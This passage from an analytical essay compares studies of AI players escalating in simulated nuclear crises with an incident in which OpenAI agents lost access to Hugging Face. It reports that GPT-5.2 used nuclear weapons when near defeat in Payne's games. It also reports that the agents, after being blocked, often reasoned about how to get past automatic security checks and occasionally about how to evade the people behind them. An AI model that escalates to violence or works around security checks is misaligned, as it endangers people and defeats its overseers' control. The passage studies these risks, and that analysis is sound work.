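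Another experiment produced much less fighting. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis over a disputed border. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect escalation, but over several turns the countries avoided war and went no further than demonstrating their nuclear forces. League and Dawson then raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Their first result suggests that Payne's rates of nuclear use may depend heavily on his scenarios and are not a sound basis for estimating how often AI systems would escalate in general.

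A response to Payne in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, calls his work thoughtful and more cautious than most of the headlines about it. The blog post *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) attributes to the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie the broader objection that a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis does not have the same value as a war game. People play war games to discover how they think under pressure, which they can't learn from a model's choices. The objection is a good one if the purpose is to prepare human leaders. It matters less for predicting what AI systems would do, but that requires some reason to think they would act the same way outside a game.

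The intrusions give a reason to doubt that AI agents would escalate as models did in the simulated crises. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons when it was close to defeat. When OpenAI's later agents lost their access to Hugging Face, several of them waited for it to come back. These were different models in very different situations, but one plausible explanation is that the games gave GPT-5.2 an enemy and a country to defend, while the agents had only a task. The most worrying case would be an agent that began with a task and came to see the people obstructing it as an enemy. OpenAI's agents had been obstructed many times by 13 July, and the investigators found that they often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, but only rarely about how to evade the people behind them.
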